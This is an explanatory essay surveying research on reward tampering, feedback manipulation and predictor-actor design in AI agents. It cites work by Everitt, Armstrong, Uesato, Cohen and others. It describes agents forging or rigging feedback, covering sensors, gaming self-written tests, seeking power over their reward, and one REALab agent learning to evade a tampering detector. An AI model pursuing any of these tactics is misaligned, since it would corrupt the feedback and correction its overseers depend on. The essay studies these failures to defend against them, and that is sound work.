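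Asterisk describes the later form of the theory, which divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex and hippocampus, builds a model of the world and makes plans. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hard-wired and supplies the signals that train the learning subsystem. It also has its own simple visual system, so it can detect some threats without relying on what the learning subsystem has learned.

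The steering subsystem has no concept of a colleague or an insult, yet people react strongly to both. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors connect such concepts to reactions. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and predicts one thing that the steering subsystem is about to do, such as produce goosebumps or start an escape. Connections that improve the prediction survive and the others weaken. An assessor trained this way can respond to an abstract idea. But it is trained on whether the predicted reaction occurred, so wanting a particular answer doesn't count in that answer's favour.

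Brains may well contain many training signals of this kind. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the region where they learn associations. But the theory's details are far from validated, according to Asterisk. Byrnes has also revised the theory since an earlier post, *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, which distinguished three kinds of learning circuit: one trained by the main reward, one by a reward tailored to a particular subsystem, and one by correct answers, such as when it would have been right to flinch. In January 2023 he added a notice that the post had "important errors", mostly about which parts of the brain do what, though he still stood by much of the larger picture. The account is better evidence that such a design is coherent than that brains use it.

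### A separate signal for what an AI says

Byrnes wants a separate signal for his solar-panel AI's reports because he expects the system's motivation to be somewhat wrong, at least during training. If designers could specify its motivation exactly, a single reward would be enough, because a system that designed panels only to help people would also report honestly. He admits he has no specific plan for building the separate signal.

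The reporting part has to learn from the planning part what the planner is doing. A planner trained to get its designs accepted could give a selective account, which the reporting part would then honestly repeat. In a later discussion, Byrnes preferred strong barriers that would make it hard for the planner to find out how the reporting part works. A designer could also let the reporting part read the planner's internal state directly, so that the planner doesn't choose what to disclose.

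The other difficulty is scoring honesty. *Reward Function Design* points out that if the reward depends only on outward behaviour, a penalty for lying looks the same to the learner as a penalty for getting caught lying. A separate signal stops the system from earning reward for solar panels by misreporting, but the system can still earn reward for reports that only seem honest. Some training therefore has to use questions whose answers the designers can check independently.

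### World models trained for accuracy or for usefulness

The same choice arises for the world model that an agent uses for planning. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Dreamer, an agent whose world model is trained on prediction. The model compresses what the agent observes into an internal state, then learns to use that state to reconstruct the observation and to predict the reward and whether the episode will continue. The actor and critic learn from sequences of events that the model imagines, but their updates don't change the model. Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer with the same settings on more than 150 tasks and found that its performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct observations.

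MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020), trains its model to be useful to the planner. The model predicts the reward, the value of the situation and the moves that the planner's search will favour. The model does not have to retain enough information to reconstruct the board or screen.

Suppose two side streets both bring a reward of 0.5, but only one passes a hospital. Training like MuZero's doesn't require a model to distinguish them as long as their rewards and onward routes are the same. If the agent later needs a hospital, it can't use that model to choose between the streets. A model trained like Dreamer's would probably have learned the difference because the streets look different.

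*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports a related limitation. MuZero's learned model was poor at evaluating policies unlike those that had produced its training data, which limited how much planning could improve the agent. This problem should shrink if the model has to serve many goals. A commenter on Demski's post noted that, in the standard setting where the agent fully observes each situation, optimal value functions contain enough information to reconstruct how the environment works.

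A model trained only to predict can waste effort on irrelevant detail. If a brake light fills 10 of an image's 10,000 pixels and every pixel counts equally, the light accounts for only a thousandth of the possible error. The model could predict the sky and road very well and still miss the light. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert and colleagues (2020) found that better one-step predictions don't always lead to better control, and they called the general problem "objective mismatch". A designer can give the brake light more weight in the loss, which directs effort to the light without favouring a prediction that it is on or off.

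By this standard, MuZero's model is still a predictor. The agent's goals determine what the model predicts, but training compares its reward forecasts with actual rewards. Its value estimates are less secure because they are trained partly on estimates for later states, as an ordinary critic's are. Training a model directly to make the agent's plans look successful is more dangerous, because the easiest way to do that is to inflate the predicted rewards.

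Eysenbach and colleagues (2022) show in *Mismatched No More* that a designer can combine the two aims more carefully. They train the model and the policy on one objective, a lower bound on the reward the agent can expect in reality. The model can depart from strict accuracy, but the objective falls when a classifier can distinguish imagined transitions from real ones. The protection depends on the quality of the classifier and of the real experience it learns from.

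Keeping the actor's updates out of the model doesn't stop the planner from exploiting the model's existing mistakes. If ten roads are each worth 0.5 and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will average about 0.65. The planner will choose that road, which will usually be worth less than its estimate. Real trips correct this error if the model keeps learning from them.

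### A predictor that knows what the actor is doing

The actor chooses where the agent looks, so it can mislead the predictor using only genuine evidence. In his exchange with Byrnes, Demski suggested making the actor transparent to the predictor. The predictor can then take the actor's plans into account.

Demski's example was a logical inductor, an idealised reasoner whose beliefs are prices in a market. Simple programs trade claims that pay out if they turn out to be true. If an actor's selective evidence repeatedly made claims about route B too expensive, a program that sold them would make money, and its growing influence would bring the price down. In theory, Demski said, an actor that uses such a predictor can't reliably fool it. A single well-timed deception might still work, because the market needs experience to discover a pattern.

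The value of knowing the actor's plan can be calculated in a small case. A route is good with probability 0.5. A good route produces a favourable report with probability 0.8, and a bad route does so with probability 0.4. The actor sees two independent reports and shows the predictor the more favourable one.

A naive predictor treats the report as if someone had picked it at random. After a favourable report, it calculates

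0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67

The predictor's belief that a route is good moves to 0.67 after a favourable report and 0.25 after an unfavourable one. The actor can show a favourable report unless both reports are unfavourable, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 on a good route and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 on a bad one. The predictor therefore sees a favourable report 96 per cent of the time on good routes and 64 per cent on bad ones, or 80 per cent overall. Its average belief is 0.8 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0.25 ≈ 0.58, although only half of the routes are good.

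A predictor that knows the selection rule uses the correct probabilities:

0.5 × 0.96 / (0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.64) = 0.60

An unfavourable report now means both reports were unfavourable, so it lowers the belief to 0.10. The average belief is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.50. The actor gains nothing by staying silent when it has no favourable report, because the informed predictor treats silence as an unfavourable report.

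Knowing the rule removes the bias, but it can't recover the evidence that the actor withheld.

| What the predictor sees | Average belief, naive | Average belief, informed | Expected squared error, naive | Expected squared error, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| One report picked at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| The better of two reports | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.218 | 0.210 |
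| The best of ten reports | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.277 | 0.249 |
| Both of two reports | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.178 | 0.178 |

With ten reports to choose from, the actor almost always finds a favourable one. The naive predictor does worse than if it had seen no report, and the informed predictor learns almost nothing.

The actor may also still have a reason to select reports. Suppose the agent takes the route whenever the predictor's belief is at least 0.6. Even when the predictor accounts for the selection rule, a report picked at random reaches that level 60 per cent of the time, and the better of two reaches it 80 per cent of the time. An actor rewarded for getting the route approved would therefore keep selecting. If the predictor received both reports, it would approve the route only 40 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of the approved routes would be good. A designer should give the predictor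 all the evidence where that is practical, and have it account for the selection rule where it isn't.

Demski made his suggestion on the condition that nothing corrupts the hardware, including the input channels. The calculation above assumes that both reports are genuine. If the actor forges a favourable report every time, a predictor that believes it is seeing the better of two reports will always hold a belief of 0.60. A predictor that knows about the forgery will stay at 0.50, which avoids false optimism, but it will learn nothing. As with the cleaning robot, correct reasoning does not protect the stored belief if the actor can overwrite it.

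The predictor also needs some channel for learning about the actor's plans. If the actor could falsify the record of how it chose the report, it might claim to have picked the report at random, and the predictor would return to 0.67. A predictor much weaker than the actor might fail to understand the actor's plans even from an honest record, which is the imbalance between subsystems that Demski and Garrabrant warned about.

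### Beliefs chosen partly for comfort

In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker model what happens when beliefs serve a purpose besides accuracy. They assume that people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, so optimism makes the present more pleasant, but it also leads to worse decisions. A person starts with the beliefs that maximise their average well-being over time, calculated with the true probabilities. They then update those beliefs by Bayes' rule and make the best decisions they can given what they believe. They can distort the odds of possible events but can't believe in impossible ones.

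Suppose a trip has a true chance of 0.5 of going well. A good trip is worth 10, and a bad trip is worth 0 with precautions and −20 without them. Precautions also reduce the trip's value by 2, whether it goes well or badly. They seem worthwhile as long as the believed chance of a bad trip, multiplied by 20, is more than 2, so the traveller takes them until the believed chance of a good trip reaches 0.9.

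| Believed chance of a good trip | Precautions | Expected value as the traveller sees it | True expected value | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Yes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Just under 0.9 | Yes | About 7 | 3 | About 5 |
| 1 | No | 10 | −5 | 2.5 |

The best belief in this model is just under 0.9, because it makes the wait more pleasant without changing what the traveller does. Complete confidence makes the wait even more pleasant, but the loss it causes outweighs the extra pleasure.

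Most decisions vary more smoothly, and for these Brunnermeier and Parker find that a little optimism usually leaves people better off. Near the best decision, the harm from a small error grows roughly with the square of the error, while the pleasure of anticipation grows in proportion to the error itself. A bias one tenth as large therefore gives about a tenth of the pleasure but does about a hundredth of the harm. In their investment example, people overestimate their returns.

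An artificial agent has no need for pleasant anticipation, and if anticipation has no weight in the model, optimism has no benefit to offset the harm it does. But a designer can accidentally create the same incentive for optimism by letting the actor's training reward high estimates. Calculating which false belief is best also requires the true probabilities. A machine that chose its beliefs this way would therefore still need an accurate predictor, and the chosen beliefs would only control its actions.

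Demski remarks that people can't fully choose what to believe, which is a different restraint. Brunnermeier and Parker's traveller can adopt any belief about a possible event, and only the losses from bad decisions discourage extreme ones. Those losses give no protection against a false belief that doesn't yet affect a decision. If the price of precautions unexpectedly rises from 2 to 3, a traveller who believes the chance of a good trip is 0.89 will value them at only 2.2 and leave them out. They are really worth 10, so leaving them out lowers the trip's true expected value from 2 to −5. A limit on how far the traveller could push the belief would have reduced the risk before anyone knew which decision the belief would affect.

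## Keeping the agent from steering its own reward function

An agent with accurate beliefs can still behave badly if it can change its reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to each situation. An incorruptible predictor would then correctly forecast high rewards for conduct that nobody wanted. Designers often can't isolate the function from the agent, because people may need to correct the function after the agent starts work, and many systems have to learn it from human feedback.

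If the goal is fixed, the designer has to remove the agent's reason for replacing it. If the agent is still learning the goal, the designer also has to keep it from steering its learning toward whichever goal is easiest to satisfy.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the fixed case with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially gives the wrong rewards, +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also step on tiles that switch either number between +1 and −1.

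Suppose the grid holds two rocks and one diamond. The reward at each step depends on what is in the goal area and on which reward function is in use.

| In the goal area | Present function (rocks +1, diamonds −1) | After tampering (both +1) | What the user wants (rocks −1, diamonds +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 3 | −1 |

An ordinary reinforcement learner maximizes the total reward it will receive, no matter which function calculates it. It therefore switches the reward for diamonds to +1, pushes everything into the goal area and receives 3 at every step, although the user would rate the result at −1.

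The remedy is to judge all future situations by the function the agent has now. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it for programs that can rewrite all of their own code. Let S be the situation and Θ the setting of the reward function. At time k, an ordinary agent maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

while an agent that uses its present reward function maximises

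R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

Under the current reward function, tampering and then collecting everything is worth 1 per step, while pushing in only the rocks is worth 2, so the agent has no reason to step on the tile, even if it understands exactly what the tile does.

The causal diagrams in the paper show why. One path of arrows leads from an action through the state of the world to the reward, which is how the user wants the agent to earn it. Another leads from the action through the reward function to the reward. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if it lies on a path from one of the agent's actions to the reward it is maximising. When the agent judges outcomes by its present reward function, there is no arrow from later functions to that reward, and its actions come too late to change the present function. The diagrams can only rule incentives out, because an arrow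 means that an influence is possible, not that the agent will use it.

One indirect path remains. If the agent passes the user, the corrected function will lead it to collect the diamond later, which its present function values at −1. An agent that takes this into account will avoid the user and gather the two rocks. This protects its reward function from tampering but also leaves the mistake in place.

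Everitt and colleagues therefore describe a second version, which plans as if its current reward function will govern all its later actions. Passing the user doesn't change how this agent values a plan, so it has no reason to take a detour. The user corrects the function, and the agent then gathers the diamond as intended. The agent can waste effort by pushing rocks into the goal area and later pushing them out again. Designers must decide whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let people change it.

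Both versions depend on the reward function being private, meaning that nothing else in the world responds to it. If other agents would cooperate only with an agent that valued diamonds, an agent that values rocks might change its reward function to get their help, because that help would bring in more rocks.

Judging by the present reward function also doesn't protect that function's inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens, and an unchanged reward function will count them as diamonds. The paper suggests basing the reward on the whole history of observations or, as Hibbard proposed, on the agent's beliefs. Using beliefs brings back the danger of tampering, this time with the agent's predictive model, but the same solution applies. An agent has no reason to change its present predictive model if it plans as though that model would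 guide all its later choices, provided that the model is private and the reward function stays fixed. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly, or the agent can look for beliefs that the function interprets wrongly.

### A constraint on the agent's expected evidence

Many goals are too vague to write down as a function. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, in which Everitt and Hutter constructed their self-deluding agent, also proposes a way to learn such goals from rewards. An agent that learns this way assumes that a true utility function gives each state of the world a value, and it treats each reward as evidence about that function.

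Treating rewards as evidence isn't enough on its own. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a chess-playing agent that assigns probability 2/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth +1. Both hypotheses value a neutral position at 0. The agent can lose on purpose and alter its sensor to report +1. That reading is impossible under the more likely hypothesis, so the agent becomes certain that losing is good and values the plan at 1. The paper proves that, without a further constraint, such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

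The constraint compares two predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will read reward r in state s, taking account of the condition of its sensor. C(r | s) is the probability, given the agent's beliefs about the goal, that state s is really worth r. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. After a deliberate loss with a fixed sensor, B gives a reading of +1 a probability of 1, but C gives it only 1/3, so the constraint forbids the action. Losing with an honest sensor is allowed, but its value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. The agent prefers the neutral position.

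As a result, the agent can't expect any permitted action to shift its beliefs about the goal in a particular direction. It can still learn from what it observes. Opening a fridge may reveal whether there is milk inside, but the decision to open it isn't evidence of milk. The constraint also means the designer doesn't have to list every way an agent might tamper with its sensor.

Everitt and Hutter tested this in a toy world of 20 states. Each state combined one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions (honest, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at +3). There were ten possible utility functions, and the agent could go directly to any state. The ordinary agent always chose a state whose sensor was stuck at +3. The constrained agent based its initial beliefs about the utility functions on two states whose sensors the designers knew to be honest, then chose among the permitted actions.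 Under most settings, the permitted actions led only to states with an honest sensor.

The experiment confirms the mathematics in a world where the agent makes one choice, receives one reward and knows what each sensor condition does. The constraint can't catch a fault that the agent doesn't foresee, because B would then be wrong. It also permits a sensor stuck at 0 wherever the agent is already certain of a reward of 0. The proof shows that the agent has no incentive to delude itself, which is weaker than showing that it never will. Everitt and Hutter call their results a tentative starting point and leave open how to extend them to a sequence of actions.

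### Learning processes that an agent can rig

Suppose an agent has to find out whether its user wants rocks or diamonds, and each is the right goal with probability 0.5. Gathering rocks pays 10 if rocks are the goal, gathering diamonds pays 4 if diamonds are, and gathering the wrong thing pays nothing. An agent that asks honestly and follows the answer expects

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

If the agent can force the user to answer "rocks", its learning process will settle on rocks and it will score 10. Forcing the answer doesn't change what the user really wants, so the result is worth only 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the user. The agent's own score rises by 3, while the value to the user falls by 2.

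Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give exact conditions for avoiding this. They define a learning process as a rule that takes the complete history h of an agent's actions and observations and assigns a probability to each possible reward function. Let e(h) be the average of those functions, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if the expected value of e(h),

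Σₕ P(h | π) e(h),

is the same for every policy π, and if this remains true from any later point in the history. In the example, honest asking leads to an equal mixture of the two reward functions, and forcing the answer leads to the rocks function alone, so the process is riggable.

A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's actions can only help it to discover those facts. If μ stands for a possible environment, the probability of a reward function R must have the form

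P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

The agent's history affects P(μ | h), its belief about which environment it is in, but not P(R | μ), the connection between an environment and the right goal.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. If the parents always agree, but the child doesn't know on what, the process is uninfluenceable, because either parent would give the same answer. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child picks the goal by picking the parent. If the two answers are independent and each is equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor", the process is unriggable but influenceable. The choice of parent doesn't change the odds of either goal, but it still determines the goal when the parents disagree.

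### How an unriggable process can still go wrong

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, since an agent can't expect to shift a fact by investigating it. The paper also proves a partial converse. For any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments gives the same predictions about observations and the same average reward function for every history. Both processes therefore lead to the same optimal behaviour.

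The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds, because it proves a mathematical match without showing that the matching process uses sensible goals. For the child with independent parents, that process has to use goals such as 1½ times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, which neither parent recommended.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal, so that it aims for the other side to win. The chance that the goal will be a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal and then loses the game.

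A riggable process can even lead the agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose that being a banker is worth 10 and being a doctor 1, that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either function. Asking the mother then yields 9 instead of 10 under the banker's function, and 0 instead of 1 under the doctor's. The agent still asks her, because her answer leads it to learn the banker's function and get 9, while the father's answer leads it to learn the doctor's function and get 1.

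The same happens with the rocks if forcing the answer reduces the reward by 2. The agent scores 8 by forcing the answer and 7 by asking honestly. Gathering rocks without asking would be better than forcing the answer under both reward functions, but the agent would remain undecided between the two functions, so it would value the rocks at only 5. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice, and that any riggable process would produce one after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions.

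The researchers tested these predictions with Q-learning on a grid of 12 squares. The agent could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each move reduced its reward by 0.1. If it asked neither parent, it considered each career equally likely to be the right goal, so it valued the money at 5 and the stethoscope at 0.5. They took the mother's answer as the correct goal and compared the ordinary agent with one whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked.

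| What the parents will say | What the ordinary agent does | Score by its own measure | Score by the mother's answer | Score of the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
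| The same answer, but unknown | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents will say "doctor", the agent already knows the answer and avoids hearing it, because hearing it would commit the agent to the less rewarding career. In the first row, the agent makes the opposite mistake and walks over to ask even though it already knows the answer.

### Goals that the agent's conduct can't change

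The comparison agent shows a general method for making a learning process uninfluenceable. If people tell an agent to pursue whatever goal is on a note they will put in an envelope an hour from now, it can forge the note. If they instead tell it to pursue the goal they would have written had they never switched it on, it gains nothing by forging the note, because a forged note isn't evidence of what they would have written.

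The method requires the agent to predict what would have happened without its influence, which may be difficult and take a lot of computation. It can also make the agent ignore a correction that people have good reason to give, because the correction doesn't count if they would never have written it without the agent's influence. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process which people can modify while the agent runs is almost certainly riggable, so an uninfluenceable one requires the designers to decide a great deal in advance.

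Alternatively, the agent can learn the true goal directly from human feedback by Bayes' rule. Everitt and colleagues show that, under assumptions like those for the present-function agent, the only reason such an agent can have to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. This is usually desirable, but it doesn't rule out interrogating the user by force. The designer must also specify how feedback depends on the true goal, because the agent never observes the true reward and so can't learn this from experience. If the specification treats forged answers as sincere, the agent will draw the wrong conclusion.

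A sound learning process protects only the agent that uses it. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* describes assistants that work alongside one another and learn their goals from people. In this setting, one assistant may gain by distorting what another learns, because this changes how the other behaves.

### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

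*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) changes which action gets the credit, whereas the designs discussed so far change what the agent maximises. The agent learns from approval, a supervisor's rating of how good an action would be, including its long-term consequences.

In the ordinary arrangement, the agent acts and then receives a rating of that action. If the action corrupts the rating, the corrupted rating reinforces it. A supervisor could prevent this by rating each proposed action before the agent carries it out, but the agent would have to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval achieves a similar effect without the wait:

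1. The agent observes its situation and draws an action from its policy.
2. It independently draws a second action, the query, from the same policy.
3. It carries out the action and asks the supervisor to rate the query.
4. It receives the rating, which its action may have corrupted.
5. It uses the rating to make the query more or less likely in future.

Suppose an agent can work, which the supervisor rates at 1, or tamper, which the supervisor rates at 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the supervisor gives. The agent starts by choosing each action half the time, and one logit determines its probability of working, as in the REINFORCE example. If the agent asks for a rating of the action it takes, a day of work moves the logit by 1 × 0.5 = +0.5 and a day of tampering moves it by 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The average change is −2.25, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupling, there are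 four equally likely cases.

| Action taken | Action rated | Rating received | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | +0.5 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 | +5.5 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | −5 |

The average is now +0.25, the same as if tampering had no effect on the ratings. The extra 10 raises the rating of work as often as that of tampering, so it cancels out, as a false baseline did in REINFORCE. But the individual updates vary much more, so the agent needs more experience to learn.

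The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every query. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings, where an action might raise only its own rating. In the example, suppose tampering adds 10 only when the agent asks about tampering. The average change is then −1, and decoupling fails. But if the agent tampers with probability ε, the average works out as

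ε(1 − ε)(1 − 10ε)

which is positive as long as ε is below 0.1. An agent that rarely tampers will rarely tamper and ask about tampering at the same moment, so honest ratings outweigh corrupted ones and training makes tampering rarer still. Without decoupling, the average is negative at every value of ε between 0 and 1. This supports the researchers' suggestion that the method may still work when the assumption fails, provided that such actions are rare to begin with.

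### Tests in REALab

To see whether agents tamper in practice, the same team built *REALab*, a simulated three-dimensional world (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). Ordinary simulators deliver the reward through a channel that the agent can't touch. REALab instead stores the feedback in the distance between two blocks on the floor, and the agent can push, carry or throw these blocks. Moving one block corrupts the feedback briefly, while moving the other corrupts it permanently.

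In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a door is worth 10. The agent opens the door by standing on a sensor. Eating the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
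|---|---|---|
| True rewards through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

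The agent with a secure channel had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent rate is a reasonable estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval had the same rate. The supervisor's ratings did not penalise tampering, so this result doesn't depend on anyone recognising tampering.

The penalty for detected tampering taught a new agent to evade the detector. The detector, a separately trained neural network, had caught every tampering episode of another agent. The new agent learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. A penalty still leaves the agent with an incentive to tamper in any way the detector misses.

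These results are strong evidence about one type of corruption in one kind of world. The researchers ran most methods only twice, though the runs differed little, and each run took about 100 million steps. The approval ratings came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards. Human supervisors would be slower and less accurate, and they would have to imagine the effects of an action the agent never took.

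### Training the actor on short horizons

The agents that learned from approval also had a short horizon. Their training gave an action no credit for later ratings, on the assumption that the supervisor had already considered later consequences. Two methods in the table used approval without decoupling, and they tampered in 18 and 26 per cent of episodes, compared with 78 per cent for ordinary rewards. Uesato and colleagues observed that these agents interfered with a block when they came across one on their way to an apple, but didn't go looking for blocks. An agent with a short horizon has no reason to create opportunities for tampering, but it still has a reason to tamper when an opportunity arises.

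The comparison changes both the horizon and the kind of feedback, so the horizon may not explain the whole difference. The policy-gradient agent earned 13.4, only about 9 per cent less than the agent with a secure channel, but its supervisor already knew how to do the task.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply the principle to multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later exploit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training improves each action without regard to the rewards that follow, and the approval supplies the foresight. The team tested the method in a gridworld, loan applications and test-driven development, where a programmer writes the tests before the program that must pass them.

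Training with a short horizon can help in test-driven development, for example. Suppose an AI system writes the tests, then the program, and receives a reward equal to the share of tests passed. Its programs pass 70 per cent of strict tests and all trivial ones. Ordinary training reinforces writing trivial tests, because they lead to a later reward of 1.0. With a short horizon, the reward for writing tests depends only on a reviewer's approval, say 0.9 for strict tests and 0.2 for trivial ones. The system learns to write strict tests, because the reward for passing them no longer affects how it writes them.

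Demski wanted the predictor to be myopic, but here the actor is. A myopic predictor can leave the actor free to plan far ahead, while training the actor myopically restricts what it can discover. If an unusual set of tests would lead to better programs, but the reviewer doesn't see why and rates it at 0.6, the system will keep writing the conventional tests. The reviewer could study the results and revise the ratings, but then later results would again affect the rewards for earlier actions. If trivial tests produced impressive results that fooled the reviewer, the revised ratings would reinforce the exploit.

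A short horizon also does not prevent an exploit that fits within one step. Designers will probably want each step to be a substantial piece of work, since people find it easier to rate a goal or an instruction than a single movement. Larger steps leave more room for tampering, which is one reason Uesato and colleagues recommend decoupling as well as a short horizon.

### Whether an agent can tell a reward from its meaning

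Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent cannot learn the difference between a reward and what the reward is meant to represent, however much evidence it gets. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them. Every reward it has received is consistent with both explanations.

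Their own account in The Decoder uses a "magic box" and an agent whose feedback is a number that a camera sees. Suppose the box shows how well things are going. On a day of useful work it shows 0.8, and on an idle day 0.3. The agent could cover the camera with a card that reads 1. It gives a probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that its reward is whatever the camera sees, and 0.9 to the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box. Spending one day idle with the card in place has an expected reward of

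0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37

which is 0.43 less than a day of work. But if the card works, the agent will gain 0.2 on every later day, an expected gain of 0.02 a day. The experiment therefore pays for itself after 22 more days. Since the number really does reach the agent through the camera, the experiment succeeds, and the agent has no reason to take the card down.

Such an agent would have a lasting reason to guard the camera. A small risk that an accident or a person will interfere with it always remains, and according to The Decoder's article, the agent could always use more energy to reduce that risk. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, likewise describe an incentive to gain power to control the reward.

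The argument applies only to advanced agents that plan in an unknown environment, can intervene in their feedback and satisfy a few other assumptions. The paper calls these assumptions plausible, but a designer can try to make one of them false.

One reply is to build the distinction into the agent instead of expecting the agent to learn it. An agent that learns its goal by Bayes' rule can start with the assumption that the number on the box is evidence about the world and that a card in front of the camera is evidence of nothing. It would then gain nothing from the card. This works if the designer has correctly described how feedback relates to the goal. The main point of Cohen and colleagues still holds, since the distinction comes from the designer and no observation could have supplied it.

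A designer can also limit how the agent pursues rewards. An agent that counted only today's reward would put up the card only if it already gave the camera hypothesis a probability above 0.71, because it would ignore the later gains that could make the experiment worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues discuss this approach and several others, and have concerns about all of them. Imitation learning copies what people do instead of maximising a reward. Quantilization picks at random from the better part of a range of ordinary actions, so it rarely settles on an extreme one. Risk aversion could make an agent reluctant to try the card. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from people's behaviour, but Everitt and Hutter point out that agents that learn this way may also alter what they observe so that the evidence favours an easier goal.

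Another reply questions whether a trained system aims at reward at all, which Cohen discusses in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, so training may produce a system that likes useful work and has never considered the camera. Hubinger's view that training tends to produce simple goals also supports this reply. This may well describe many systems, but it is only a prediction about what training produces, and a designer who relies on it has no protection if the system does come to aim at the reward.

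Decoupled approval avoids part of the problem because it only has to keep corrupted ratings from reinforcing the actions that corrupted them. The agent doesn't need to know what a rating means. However, the method affects how training changes the agent, so it can't guarantee how a trained agent will behave in situations unlike those it trained on. Uesato and colleagues leave that question open.

### What each design assumes about the feedback channel

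If observations can't separate a reward from its meaning, every design has to rely on some assumption about how feedback reaches the agent.

| Design | Assumption about the feedback | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judging by the present reward function | The function receives genuine inputs, and nothing else responds to the function | The agent sticks pictures of diamonds on its lens |
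| Value reinforcement learning | The agent can predict what a faulty sensor will show, and its two predictions agree whenever the sensor is honest | A sensor fails in a way the agent didn't foresee |
| Learning the true goal directly | The designer has correctly described how feedback depends on the goal | The agent treats a forged answer as sincere |
| Following what people would have said | The agent can predict their feedback in a world without its influence | People change their minds for a good reason after the agent starts |
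| Decoupled approval | Tampering shifts the ratings of all actions equally, and the supervisor rates accurately | Tampering raises only its own rating |
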